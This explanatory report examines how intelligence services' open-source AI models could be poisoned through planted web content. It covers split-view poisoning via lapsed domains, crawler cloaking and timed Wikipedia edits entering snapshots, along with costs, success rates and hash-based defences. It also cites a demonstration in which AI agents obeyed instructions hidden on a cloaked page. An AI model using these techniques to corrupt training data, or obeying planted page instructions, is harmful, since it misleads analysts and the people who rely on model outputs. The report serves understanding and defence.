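# Poisoning Open-Source Intelligence Models by Planting Content on the Web and Social Media

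## What do open-source intelligence models learn from, and what does poisoning them mean?

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available material, such as newspapers, broadcasts, websites, social media posts and commercial satellite images. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise and its predecessor have supplied such material to other US agencies since 1941, according to Pulju (2024), in *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*, the record of a roundtable of officials and private-sector practitioners. Jason Barrett, the US intelligence community's executive for OSINT, told the roundtable that open sources could satisfy 60 to 70 percent of the country's intelligence requirements, and an official of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought 80 percent was possible. Both men work on open-source programmes, and participants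 wanted more funding for them, so the figures were probably meant partly to win support.

Nobody can read all of this material, so intelligence services use machine-learning models to translate, sort and summarise text, identify objects in pictures and answer analysts' questions. Such a model learns from a training corpus, a large collection of text or images. For open-source work, much of that corpus comes from places where anyone can post, including the people a service is watching. Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering data that a model will learn from, to change how it behaves. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that an adversary who corrupts a widely reused public dataset can influence a classified model without breaching a classified network. Whether that holds for a given system depends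 on how it takes in new material.

### From a post to an analyst's screen

Suppose a man who lives beside a naval harbour posts a photograph of three grey ships, with a caption saying they arrived last night. He may be an enthusiast, or the navy may have asked him to post it, and no one can tell which from the photograph.

Either a crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) finds the post because it names the harbour, or a commercial supplier sells the post to the service as part of a feed. TRS, a Chinese company that sells OSINT tools to defence customers, claims to have collected more than 500 billion items in over 130 languages, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), written for the security company Recorded Future. Software then removes duplicates and spam and translates the caption. Hershkovitz points out that this cleaning can also remove the small oddities that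 would have shown tampering.

Next, a person or, increasingly, another model labels the post with tags such as naval vessel, place, date and tone. Haver describes a Chinese patent application, filed in June 2024 by the War Research Institute of the Academy of Military Science, that proposes using a large language model (LLM) for this job. An LLM is a system that learns from text to predict and produce language. This one would turn political and economic reports from the internet into a structured dataset of events. The applicants favour machine labelling because it is fast and needs little labour, but it also means that fewer people look at each item.

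A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the computer compares the model's output for each example with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the total error over the corpus. If x is a post, y its label and f(x; θ) the model's output with parameters θ, training looks for the θ that minimises the sum of the errors between f(x; θ) and y. A planted post adds another term to that sum. Language models don't need labels in their broad first training because the right answer is the next word of the text, so whoever writes the text also supplies the answers.

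Before release, the developers test the model on clean material that they kept out of training. Hershkovitz notes that a well-made poison does not lower the scores on these tests, so the model passes. The analyst then receives an alert, a summary or an answer, and may never see the harbour photograph.

The photograph's effect on training depends on its inclusion probability and the poison rate. The inclusion probability is the chance that the photograph gets through collection and filtering into the final corpus. The poison rate is the share of that corpus that somebody planted, measured in documents, images or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). One photograph among a hundred million is a tiny share of the whole corpus, but it may be a large share of what the corpus contains about that harbour.

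### Where planted material can get in

The oldest material an open-source intelligence model learns from comes from pretraining. An agency that wants a language tool usually starts with an existing model, which a company has pretrained on a huge corpus, much of it from the public web. Companies that publish a model's parameters seldom publish the corpus, so the agency usually cannot inspect what the model learned from. Anyone who plants text to influence pretraining competes with the rest of the web and has to guess which model the agency will choose. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites.

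Fine-tuning is the later, narrower training that fits a general model to a task, and an agency can use its own collection for it. The people under observation can influence this data much more easily than general training data, since it is about them and they write part of it. Hershkovitz argues that such datasets are easier to influence because they are small and focused. The same number of planted items does produce a higher poison rate in a small dataset, but people can also check a small dataset by hand. Some systems may also have a retraining pipeline, which regularly collects, filters and labels new data and updates the model with it. Each round gives the people under observation another chance to influence the model, though the effects of repetition need separate evidence.

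A retrieval system instead keeps a searchable store of documents, typically with each passage turned into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When an analyst asks about the harbour, the system turns the question into numbers too, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the question. A false caption in the store can produce a false answer within minutes of collection. But the caption does not change the model's parameters, and once someone deletes it, the next answer is free of it.

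Hershkovitz counts contamination of a retrieval store as a form of poisoning. Reserving the term for training data is more useful because the remedies differ. Deleting a contaminated document repairs a retrieval system, but a poisoned model needs retraining on clean data or direct edits to its parameters, which may not work. He is right, however, that the two problems can overlap. If an agency later fine-tunes its model on retrieved documents, a planted caption in them becomes training data and affects the model's parameters.

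### What is public about real systems

OSIRIS, a tool of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, is the best-documented American case, though American cases are poorly documented overall. Pulju records that it applies generative AI to open-source material for the whole US intelligence community and reached initial operational capability in 2023. In an interview published by Fortune (2024), the CIA's technology chief said it was the only large-scale use of an LLM that the agency had disclosed. Ewbank, the CIA's former deputy director for digital innovation, writes in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that OSIRIS summarises large volumes of OSINT and lets users question it through a chatbot. It does not write finished analysis.

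The best clue to OSIRIS's design comes from before its launch, when Randy Nixon, the head of the Open Source Enterprise, told Bloomberg that analysts would get answers with sources attached and be able to see the original source, as Executive Gov reported. This suggests a retrieval system, in which case OSIRIS would most likely look up a planted post and show it to a user, without the post changing the model. But other trained models process material before it reaches OSIRIS. Ewbank describes what OSIRIS summarises as the product of AI workflows, and she lists triage, translation and transcription among the CIA's uses of AI. A triage model that failed to flag material about one harbour would keep the photograph out of the store, so the chatbot could not retrieve it.

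More detail has come out of China, mostly because its military institutes publish papers and file patents. Haver, who collected these, did not test the technical claims and warned that sellers have reason to exaggerate. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described a model for military OSINT that they had built on Llama 13B, a model from the American company Meta that is small by present standards. They argued that a specialised model was needed because existing LLMs made up too much to be used directly in OSINT. They also claimed that theirs could support intelligence analysis and command decisions.

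TRS, the company with the 500 billion items, claims to have gone further and delivered a product. Its 2024 annual report describes an OSINT model derived from a larger in-house model with a DeepSeek model as its foundation, and lists customers including "multiple defense departments" and two military universities. Haver judges from this that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is likely using DeepSeek's models for intelligence. That judgment is reasonable, but it rests on a sales claim.

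The most informative document is a patent application from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of a state-owned arms group. Haver dates it to December 2024 in her summary, but in her detailed account the academy filed in October 2024 and received the patent in May 2025. The designers start from ChatGLM, a Chinese open model, and fine-tune it on five kinds of intelligence: open sources, human sources, intercepted signals, geospatial data and technical data on weapons. They build nine datasets from this material and derive two more from those nine. One is a vector dataset, updated in real time, which helps supply the model's inputs, meaning it serves retrieval. The other is a set of instruction examples for fine-tuning, which military specialists filter, check and supplement, and which the operators update "periodically".

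This patent is the closest thing to a public description of a retraining pipeline for intelligence. Its human check applies to retraining, the slower route, and not to retrieval. A false caption about the harbour could enter the retrieval store immediately, but to change the model it would have to get past a specialist who may know which ships belong there. The patent does not specify how often the model is retrained or how many examples each specialist has to read. It also describes only a design, and the system may never have run.

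*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In several, the PLA sought systems that would crawl news, social media and business data to forecast social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. Many of the contracts were small and ran for three to six months, which looks more like experimentation than deployment, and Probasco and colleagues could not establish whether the PLA had adopted any of the results.

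News reports from 2026 describe intelligence agencies' growing use of AI but give little detail about how the systems are designed. Edwards (2026) reports in *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* that the DIA has expanded its AI and OSINT work to support cyber intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech."

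In November, hackers broke into an unclassified open-source intelligence system, affecting the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026). *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a source who said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. The system analyses news, satellite imagery and paid data feeds, according to *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (ThreatRoundup, 2026). These accounts describe disruption and some exposed information, but no altered training data. An intruder who could write to such a system might poison it directly, whereas an attacker who plants content on the web doesn't need to break in.

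No service has said publicly whether it retrains its models on what it collects, or how often. The CIA has not said which LLM OSIRIS uses or whether anyone has fine-tuned it on the agency's own holdings. It is also not known how much new material a person reads before a model learns from it. If a service never retrains on its collection, the man at the harbour can reach its models only through someone else's pretraining corpus, which is unlikely to work. If it retrains every week with light checking, he has a new chance each week to get planted content into the training data.

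### Poisoning, deception and evasion

Intelligence services have always had to deal with forged documents and staged photographs, which work only if someone sees them and believes them. Poisoned training data can work without anyone looking at it. The harbour photograph can affect a model that then sorts ten thousand other photographs, and an analyst who relies on the sorting has no particular reason to think about that harbour. Exposing the hoax also doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas a person who learns of it can stop believing it.

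The distinction matters when interpreting governments' warnings. Chinese military writers have worried about fabricated open-source material for years. In June 2020, the PLA's official newspaper warned that rival agencies could use deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic pictures or recordings, to interfere with intelligence work. In November 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science said competitors might produce fake technical documents to mislead Chinese work on foreign defence technology. A 2024 article from the National University of Defense Technology added that deepfakes make it harder to exploit the mass of online information, and scholars at a Chinese police university wrote of "false information pollution" the same year. Haver, who gathered these warnings, concludes that the PLA is likely concerned about foreign counterintelligence planting false material, and advises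 Western services to prepare for China to do the same to them.

American officials have voiced a similar worry. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the US open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026 calls for new tradecraft and training to counter the dangers of generative AI, including false information. Both sides' stated fear is mainly that false material will mislead intelligence personnel. Corrupting a model's training would go further, and these warnings are not evidence that anyone has done so.

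Poisoning also differs from evasion, in which an attacker crafts a single input, such as a picture or sentence, that a finished model gets wrong. Evasion leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Hershkovitz illustrates latent poisoning with an experiment in which a small sticker made image models read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The experiment is an example of poisoning only if somebody had first put stickered signs into the training data. If the models had learned from clean pictures, the sticker exploited an existing weakness, and cleaning the corpus would not have helped.

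### What a poisoner might want

The crudest aim is to make a model worse at everything. A government that expects demonstrations might flood social media with fake protest reports, so that a foreign service's protest detector trains on them and raises frequent false alarms. Analysts would soon stop checking it. Hershkovitz cites a 2018 laboratory study as evidence that poisoning can do serious general damage. The study tested models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and poisoned training data changed the predicted dose for three quarters of patients by an average of about 93 percent. However, those were simple regression models, and the researchers used optimisation to find the most harmful training points. Someone posting to the open web lacks that control over the training data, because the collector chooses what to keep. General damage also tends to get noticed, which makes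 it less useful to a patient adversary.

A less conspicuous aim is to change what a model outputs on one subject, which might loosely be called its belief. Hershkovitz imagines a foreign actor who manipulates forum posts over several months, until a model of public sentiment underestimates hostility in certain regions. The posts don't have to be false. A few hundred friendly ones are enough if the model learns mood from how often people express it. An attacker could also target a factual matter, such as whether a certain factory makes fertiliser or explosives. The obvious targets are data voids, subjects with so little reliable material that a few dubious sources dominate, and many of these interest intelligence services.

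Sometimes the poisoner wants to cause one particular error. In another of Hershkovitz's hypothetical cases, a drone system is trained on pictures of enemy vehicles labelled "civilian truck" and then under-reports threats. This attack requires control over the labels, but a person who posts pictures online usually controls only the picture and its caption. The attacker has to mislead whoever does the labelling, or hope that a machine copies the label from the caption. The error can also target a group of people. A model that flags online radicalisation might work properly for most people but wrongly mark the posts of one minority as high-risk, and its overall accuracy would still look fine.

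A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Hershkovitz gives the example of a satellite-imagery tool that classifies any ship painted with a certain symbol as friendly. Ordinary testing misses this because the testers do not know the symbol and have no pictures of it. Backdoors are a particular concern in intelligence because the party under observation can publish the photographs the model learns from and later paint the symbol on its ships. It can also leave the symbol unused until a crisis.

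All of these intelligence examples are invented, and there is no publicly documented case of someone poisoning an intelligence service's model through planted content. Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases of data poisoning: Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that users corrupted in 2016; attacks on Wikipedia and on LAION, a large image dataset; the Pravda network; and the warfarin study. In none of them was the victim an intelligence service. He writes in his summary that poisoning is no longer hypothetical, but in the body of the memorandum he calls attacks on the training of deployed language models "largely theoretical". The more cautious wording better fits the record for intelligence systems. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a service that found a poisoned model would have every reason to keep it secret, and a service might not detect the poisoning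 if it was done well.

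## How can a dataset be altered after it has been checked?

The attack on the LAION image dataset, one of the four poisoning cases that Hershkovitz lists, was a demonstration, and no data was poisoned. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that they could have replaced pictures in ten popular datasets after the makers had checked them, and calculated what it would have cost. They called the method split-view poisoning because the people who check a dataset and the people who later download it see different things.

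### A dataset made of links

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses where images can be found, not collections of the images themselves. LAION-5B, which the non-profit group LAION released in 2022, is a table of more than five billion web addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the picture appeared. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies would raise copyright and privacy problems. So anyone training a model on LAION-5B downloads the table and runs a program that fetches each picture from the website that hosts it.

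The makers use software to check the pictures. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked for CommonPool, a later dataset with 12.8 billion entries. Its makers took addresses from web archives covering 2014 to 2022, downloaded the pictures, threw out those that their filters flagged as sexual or toxic, removed duplicates and published a table of the remaining addresses. Nothing guarantees that someone who downloads a picture from one of these addresses a year later will get the same picture that the makers checked. The caption stays the same because it is in the table.

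Websites also change hands. The holder of a domain name pays a regular fee, and when the payments stop, anyone can buy the name and decide what its server sends out. Criminals have long bought lapsed domains, including those of defunct banks, to exploit the trust that people and software still place in them. Someone who buys one to poison a dataset doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when. But the buyer can't add addresses to the table or rewrite its captions, and can use only the listed domains that have lapsed.

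Suppose the photograph of three grey ships was on a ship-spotter's website, and a dataset's makers listed its address. If the ship-spotter later gave up the site, a new owner could put a picture of a ferry at the same address. Anyone who downloaded the images after that would get the ferry with the caption about grey ships, however carefully the makers had checked the original.

### What the domains cost

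In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in the ten datasets, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then ranked the domains for sale by images per dollar and added up how many images an attacker could get for $1,000.

| Dataset (release year) | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Exact hashes |
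|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi (2022) | 2,266 million | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang (2022) | 1,272 million | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | None |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the study |
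| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the study |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the study |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes, but few tools check them |
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 million | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, but few tools check them |

Older datasets are generally more exposed because their domains have had longer to lapse, but new ones can be vulnerable too. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for less than $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting them and some domains had lapsed in that time. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) would have cost $60 a year.

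This attack works only if people are still downloading the datasets. To find out whether they were, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged requests for twelve months from August 2022. About 15 million requests came in each month, many of them from ordinary crawlers and stray visitors. The researchers counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 percent of the pictures they controlled in a dataset, including some from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For CC-3M, these criteria reduced the count from 2,401 internet addresses to 64.

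By this count, the researchers could have poisoned over 800 downloads. The paper attributes that total to six months of data, but the server ran for twelve, so the monthly rate is uncertain by a factor of two. The strict counting rule misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses or took only part of a dataset. But a download doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the data, and the study doesn't identify the downloaders. The server sent them all a "not found" message instead of a picture.

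These figures are out of date. Some of the domains will have been sold since and others will have lapsed, so $60 is not a reliable guide to today's price. But people have kept using datasets made of links. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its smaller relatives, half a million of them in October 2024 alone. That figure comes from Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the tables, so it presumably counts downloads of the tables rather than complete collections of the pictures, and it can't be compared with the 800.

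### A thousand copies of one picture

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether such a small share of a dataset could change a model. They used OpenCLIP, an open version of a type of model that learns to match captions with pictures. The model turns each picture or piece of text into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar for matching pictures and captions, and less similar for mismatched ones. To classify a picture I, the model picks the label c whose list g(c) has the smallest angle to the picture's list f(I).

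Someone who buys lapsed domains can change the pictures hosted there but not the captions in the dataset, so the researchers looked for entries with suitable captions. For the label "apple", they found 1,000 entries in LAION-400M that had the word in the caption and a picture on a domain that was for sale. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated one. Training on these entries moved the model's numerical representation of that picture closer to its representation of apples. They did the same for ten labels, with a different picture for each, and kept the total cost of the domains under $1,000.

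The 1,000 replaced images make up 0.00025 percent of LAION-400M, and the attack worked for 60 percent of the pictures. In a second test, the researchers paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset's labels marked as unsafe. They wanted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to flag these pictures as indecent. The success rate was above 90 percent according to the paper's main text, but 90 percent according to its appendix.

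Earlier experiments had poisoned datasets of three million images and let the attacker write the captions. Strikingly, the attack still worked on a dataset over a hundred times larger with the captions fixed. But the evidence is thin, consisting of twenty pictures and one training run. That run contained all the attacks at once, so the model saw about 20,000 planted images in total (0.005 percent of the dataset). The planted images were also identical copies, which software can find easily. Dataset makers usually remove duplicates before they publish the table, but these would appear only afterwards. A developer who checked for duplicates again after downloading would probably have removed most of this poison.

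For intelligence work, a bigger limitation is that each attack changed the model's label for one exact picture. A navy that wanted a new frigate to pass for a ferry would need the model to misclassify photographs that nobody has taken yet. The error might well spread to near-identical pictures, since the model gives them similar numbers, but the experiment did not measure whether it affects other views of the same object. The method suits someone who wants a model to misclassify a particular image already in circulation, such as a well-known photograph of a weapon.

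### Has anyone done it?

The researchers looked for real attacks and found none. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, one domain met these criteria. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every request. An exact comparison of files turned up two more domains, but both registrations had lapsed temporarily and the same owners had re-encoded the images.

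For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the numbers that a CLIP model had computed from the original pictures. They compared these with downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images, nearly half the dataset, had changed at least slightly. These images were spread over 4.2 million domains. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious.

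This is decent evidence that nobody had poisoned either dataset on a large scale by August 2022. It is much weaker evidence against small attacks, because a thousand swapped pictures are hard to find among 183 million changed ones. The search also depended on a change of ownership, so it would have missed original owners who replaced the pictures on their own websites, and they are the main concern in intelligence work.

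### Hashes and what they cost

A simple defence uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short code. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same code as a given one. The dataset's makers publish the code H(x) of each original picture x beside its address. The downloader computes H(x′) for the picture x′ that arrives and discards it if the codes differ.

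When Carlini and colleagues submitted their paper to a leading security conference, reviewers complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so exposes no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. Both are right, which leaves the question of why people omit a protection that has been available all along.

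The main reason for not requiring hash checks is that they reject harmless changes too. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others, or uploaded better versions. A developer who insisted on matching hashes would have lost 62 percent of the images still online. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

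Checking images against a perceptual hash, which stays roughly the same when someone resizes a picture, would keep more of them. COYO-700M includes these hashes. However, an attacker can craft a different picture with a matching hash, so the check mostly catches accidental changes.

After the researchers contacted them, maintainers added exact hashes to six datasets: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. CommonPool has had SHA-256 hashes from the start, which *DataComp* (2023) describes as a precaution against poisoning. But MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which all appeared after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper, came without hashes. Publishing hashes also isn't enough if download scripts don't check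 them, and only one of the six most popular scripts for FaceScrub did, as did only one of the six for PubFig.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version to users who state their affiliation and accept conditions. LAION (2024) writes that it had computed image hashes in March 2023 because of Carlini and colleagues' work, and that these later helped it find 2,236 suspect links without opening them. However, LAION had put the dataset together in the summer of 2022, and a hash can only show whether a file has changed since the hash was computed. If LAION computed the hashes from a fresh download, they would not reveal any pictures that somebody had swapped between those dates.

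The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in America, Britain, Australia and New Zealand have since addressed split-view poisoning in official guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025). They call the attack a viable threat even from people with few resources. They advise dataset makers to publish hashes and to download their own data again periodically to look for changes. Users are advised to check every file against its hash when they download it and to discard any that fail. The agencies don't discuss how much data a user would lose this way.

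### A different page for the crawler

An agency that crawls the web itself has no published table that an outsider could exploit, but it is still exposed to cloaking, in which a web server shows different content to different visitors. The server can try to identify crawlers by their internet address, the browser description that most requests include, and their behaviour, which tends to differ from people's. A crawler might store one version of a page about the harbour, while an analyst who opens the page to check it sees another. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk about the paper, Carlini pointed out that buying domains is just one way to show different viewers different content.

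Websites already recognise crawlers routinely. Cloudflare, which carries over 16 percent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). In the following six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked ordinary search crawlers. These sites only block crawlers, but a site that served them false pages would have to recognise them in the same way.

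Disguising a downloader as a browser may not do much to hide it. The img2dataset tool presents itself as Firefox 72, a browser version from February 2020, and 77 percent of the traffic that Carlini and colleagues received carried that description. Few people can still have been using such an old browser in 2022, so the description made the tool easy to recognise. Most downloaders also requested the pictures in the same order as the dataset's table, which helped to identify them. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes sending AI tools to visit test websites, then collecting and analysing the traces they left.

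The best numbers on cloaking come from research on phishing, in which criminals build fake login pages to steal passwords. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an analysis that found cloaking in 2,831 of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages for building such pages. It also cites a test of 23 security companies' crawlers, which were easy to recognise because they used too few internet addresses and their browsers looked too much alike. Scanners that repeatedly visit from the same network therefore tend to miss the phishing page.

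Phishing scanners are the nearest measured parallel to an agency's crawler, which also has to visit hostile websites repeatedly. However, a phisher shows the scanner a harmless page and people the malicious one, whereas a poisoner would do the reverse. The phishing research is about catching fraud, and it did not test training or retrieval.

Work on cloaking against AI systems has so far dealt with what they read while doing a task. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) set up a small website that showed AI agents a different page from the one people saw. Agents running on three leading models all followed the instructions planted on that page. The demonstration used only the author's own site and one coding tool, and it did not change the models' parameters.

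There seems to be no public study of cloaking against crawlers that collect training data. But *terms.txt* (2026) reports that more than a third of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify came from mixed-use bots, which collect for more than one purpose, and that blocking one to keep text out of training can also remove a website from search. A false page served to a mixed-use bot could end up in both a retrieval store and a training corpus.

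Hashes don't help with a general crawl. Carlini and colleagues concede that such a crawl has no trusted first copy to compare with, and that a web page can legitimately change in any way. An agency could fetch the same page twice, once with its usual crawler and once as an ordinary visitor on another network, and compare the results. This would catch crude cloaking, but it would also raise many false alarms on news sites that change between visits.

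It is not publicly known how easily a watched government could recognise an intelligence service's crawler. The government has good reason to try, and its own websites log every visit.

### An agency that keeps its own copies

Buying lapsed domains works only if there is a gap between the check and the download. An agency avoids this gap if it saves each picture when it first collects it, then checks and trains on the saved file. If the ship-spotter gives up his site and a foreign navy buys it, the agency's copy stays the same. Someone could still tamper with the stored files, so the NSA guidance recommends a signed database where users can add entries but can't change old ones without being noticed. The operators should verify the database before each training run and stop if the check fails.

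In practice, the content a model learns from can still differ from the content that was checked. If a commercial supplier delivers posts as text with links to the pictures, the agency downloads the pictures after the supplier has checked them. A labeller who clicks through to the live page may tag one picture while the model learns from another. An agency that downloads old material again, perhaps to replace lost files or get sharper versions, faces the same risk as someone who downloads LAION years after its release.

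The organisations being observed are also better placed to alter a dataset than a stranger who buys lapsed domains. A defence ministry or a shipyard already controls its own websites, so it can change the photographs and captions at any time at no extra cost.

Keeping copies doesn't protect a model that the agency got from somebody else. An image model pretrained on LAION-400M learned from whatever its developers received when they downloaded the images, and the agency may not know when they did so or whether they checked the hashes. CommonPool's makers write that they don't condone its use in surveillance or military applications, but they released the table under an open licence, and an agency could also acquire a model trained on it without knowing. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues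 (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet public datasets and outside models. Their programme searched finished models for tampering and did not examine training data.

Language models are less exposed to this attack. Much of their text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the contents of web pages, so everyone who downloads the same archive file gets the same text, even if the websites have since changed. The Llama, ChatGLM and DeepSeek models behind the Chinese military systems are primarily language models, so lapsed image domains are probably a minor concern for them. But the archive also preserves whatever was on a page when it was collected, even a false Wikipedia edit that somebody corrected ten minutes later.

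## How can an edit be timed to enter a snapshot before it is reverted?

Anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But people who train models on Wikipedia mostly download a snapshot, because the site's rules forbid crawling the live pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, publishes these fixed copies of the whole encyclopedia on a schedule. Each snapshot contains the text each page had when it was copied.

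Suppose someone edits the article on the naval harbour to say that the three grey ships belong to a fisheries agency, and an editor corrects it ten minutes later. If Wikimedia copied the page during those ten minutes, the false sentence stays in that snapshot permanently and can reach every model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning, because the edit enters the snapshot before editors can remove it. The attacker needs only a few minutes on someone else's page, rather than the lasting control of a web address that split-view poisoning requires.

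Brief vandalism on Wikipedia has already spread to systems that copy its content. *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) describes how vandals added critical text and inappropriate images to Donald Trump's article, which Siri then showed to people who asked about him. This was a retrieval failure, so unlike a poisoned snapshot, it lasted only until the system indexed the corrected page.

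### Why the copying times were predictable

When Carlini and colleagues did their study in 2022, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day, with several programs running in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in numerical order. Wikimedia published the start time live, and the pace hardly changed between snapshots. If a program reached the harbour article nine hours after the start of one snapshot, it would probably take about nine hours in the next.

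Snapshots don't record when each article was copied, but the researchers estimated this from Wikipedia's public edit history. An article must have been copied after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first one that doesn't. For a rarely edited article, this might leave a gap of several days, but the programs copied articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrowed it. The researchers' estimates of past copying times were off by at most 27 minutes on average. When they used these estimates to predict copying times for the next snapshot, most predictions were within about half an hour of the actual time.

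### How many edits would get in

A timed edit fails if it is made after the program has copied the article, or so early that an editor reverts it before the copy is made.

Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia's edit history to estimate how long malicious edits last, because they thought it unethical to vandalise the site themselves. They took all the edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by searching editors' comments for words such as "revert". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it, and measured the time between them. About 32 percent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. The two timing errors are about half an hour each, or roughly an hour in total, so a well-timed edit had a fair chance of lasting until the snapshot.

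They then made a stricter estimate. For each article, the chance of success is (1 − L)(1 − R), where L is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise, and R is the probability that an editor reverts it before the copying. They averaged this over all articles and chose the timing that gave the highest average, which was 6.5 percent. This is much lower than 32 percent because they cautiously used the earliest possible copying time to decide whether an edit was late, and the latest possible one to decide whether it had survived.

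The paper presents 6.5 percent as the share of English Wikipedia's documents that an attacker could have poisoned if there were no other defences. But to reach that share, the attacker would have to edit every article on the site within about a day. English Wikipedia has 7.6 million articles and receives an edit every six seconds on average, according to *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, a dataset description from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service. At that pace, 7.6 million edits would take 17 months. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5 percent.

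The 6.5 percent figure is more useful as the chance that a single timed edit enters a snapshot, about one in fifteen. The paper puts the average time to catch vandalism at 2.5 hours, so an edit made at a random moment would have had only about a 0.7 percent chance of landing in one of the month's two snapshots. Rate limits do little to stop someone who only wants to change the article on one harbour. That person can also try again, which the 6.5 percent doesn't account for, though editors who keep reverting the same claim are likely to block the account or lock the page.

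These numbers are rough. The comment search found only some of the reversions, and it understated how long a bad edit had lasted if someone else had edited the page in between. It also didn't distinguish vandalism from honest mistakes and disputes between editors, which may take longer to resolve. And it left out false edits that nobody reverted. A dull, plausible sentence about fisheries might stay for months, so it wouldn't need to be timed.

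Carlini and colleagues measured whether planted text could enter a Wikipedia snapshot, but they didn't train a model to test its effect. That effect would depend partly on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied over 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but only 1.5 percent of the Pile, a later open corpus. Poisoning 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would therefore have poisoned about 0.1 percent of the Pile. However, Wikimedia Enterprise notes that some developers repeat Wikipedia several times in their training data, so a model may be trained on the same false sentence more than once.

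### Other languages

The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset used to train multilingual models. Their estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. They again thought that bans and rate limits made such large shares unlikely in practice.

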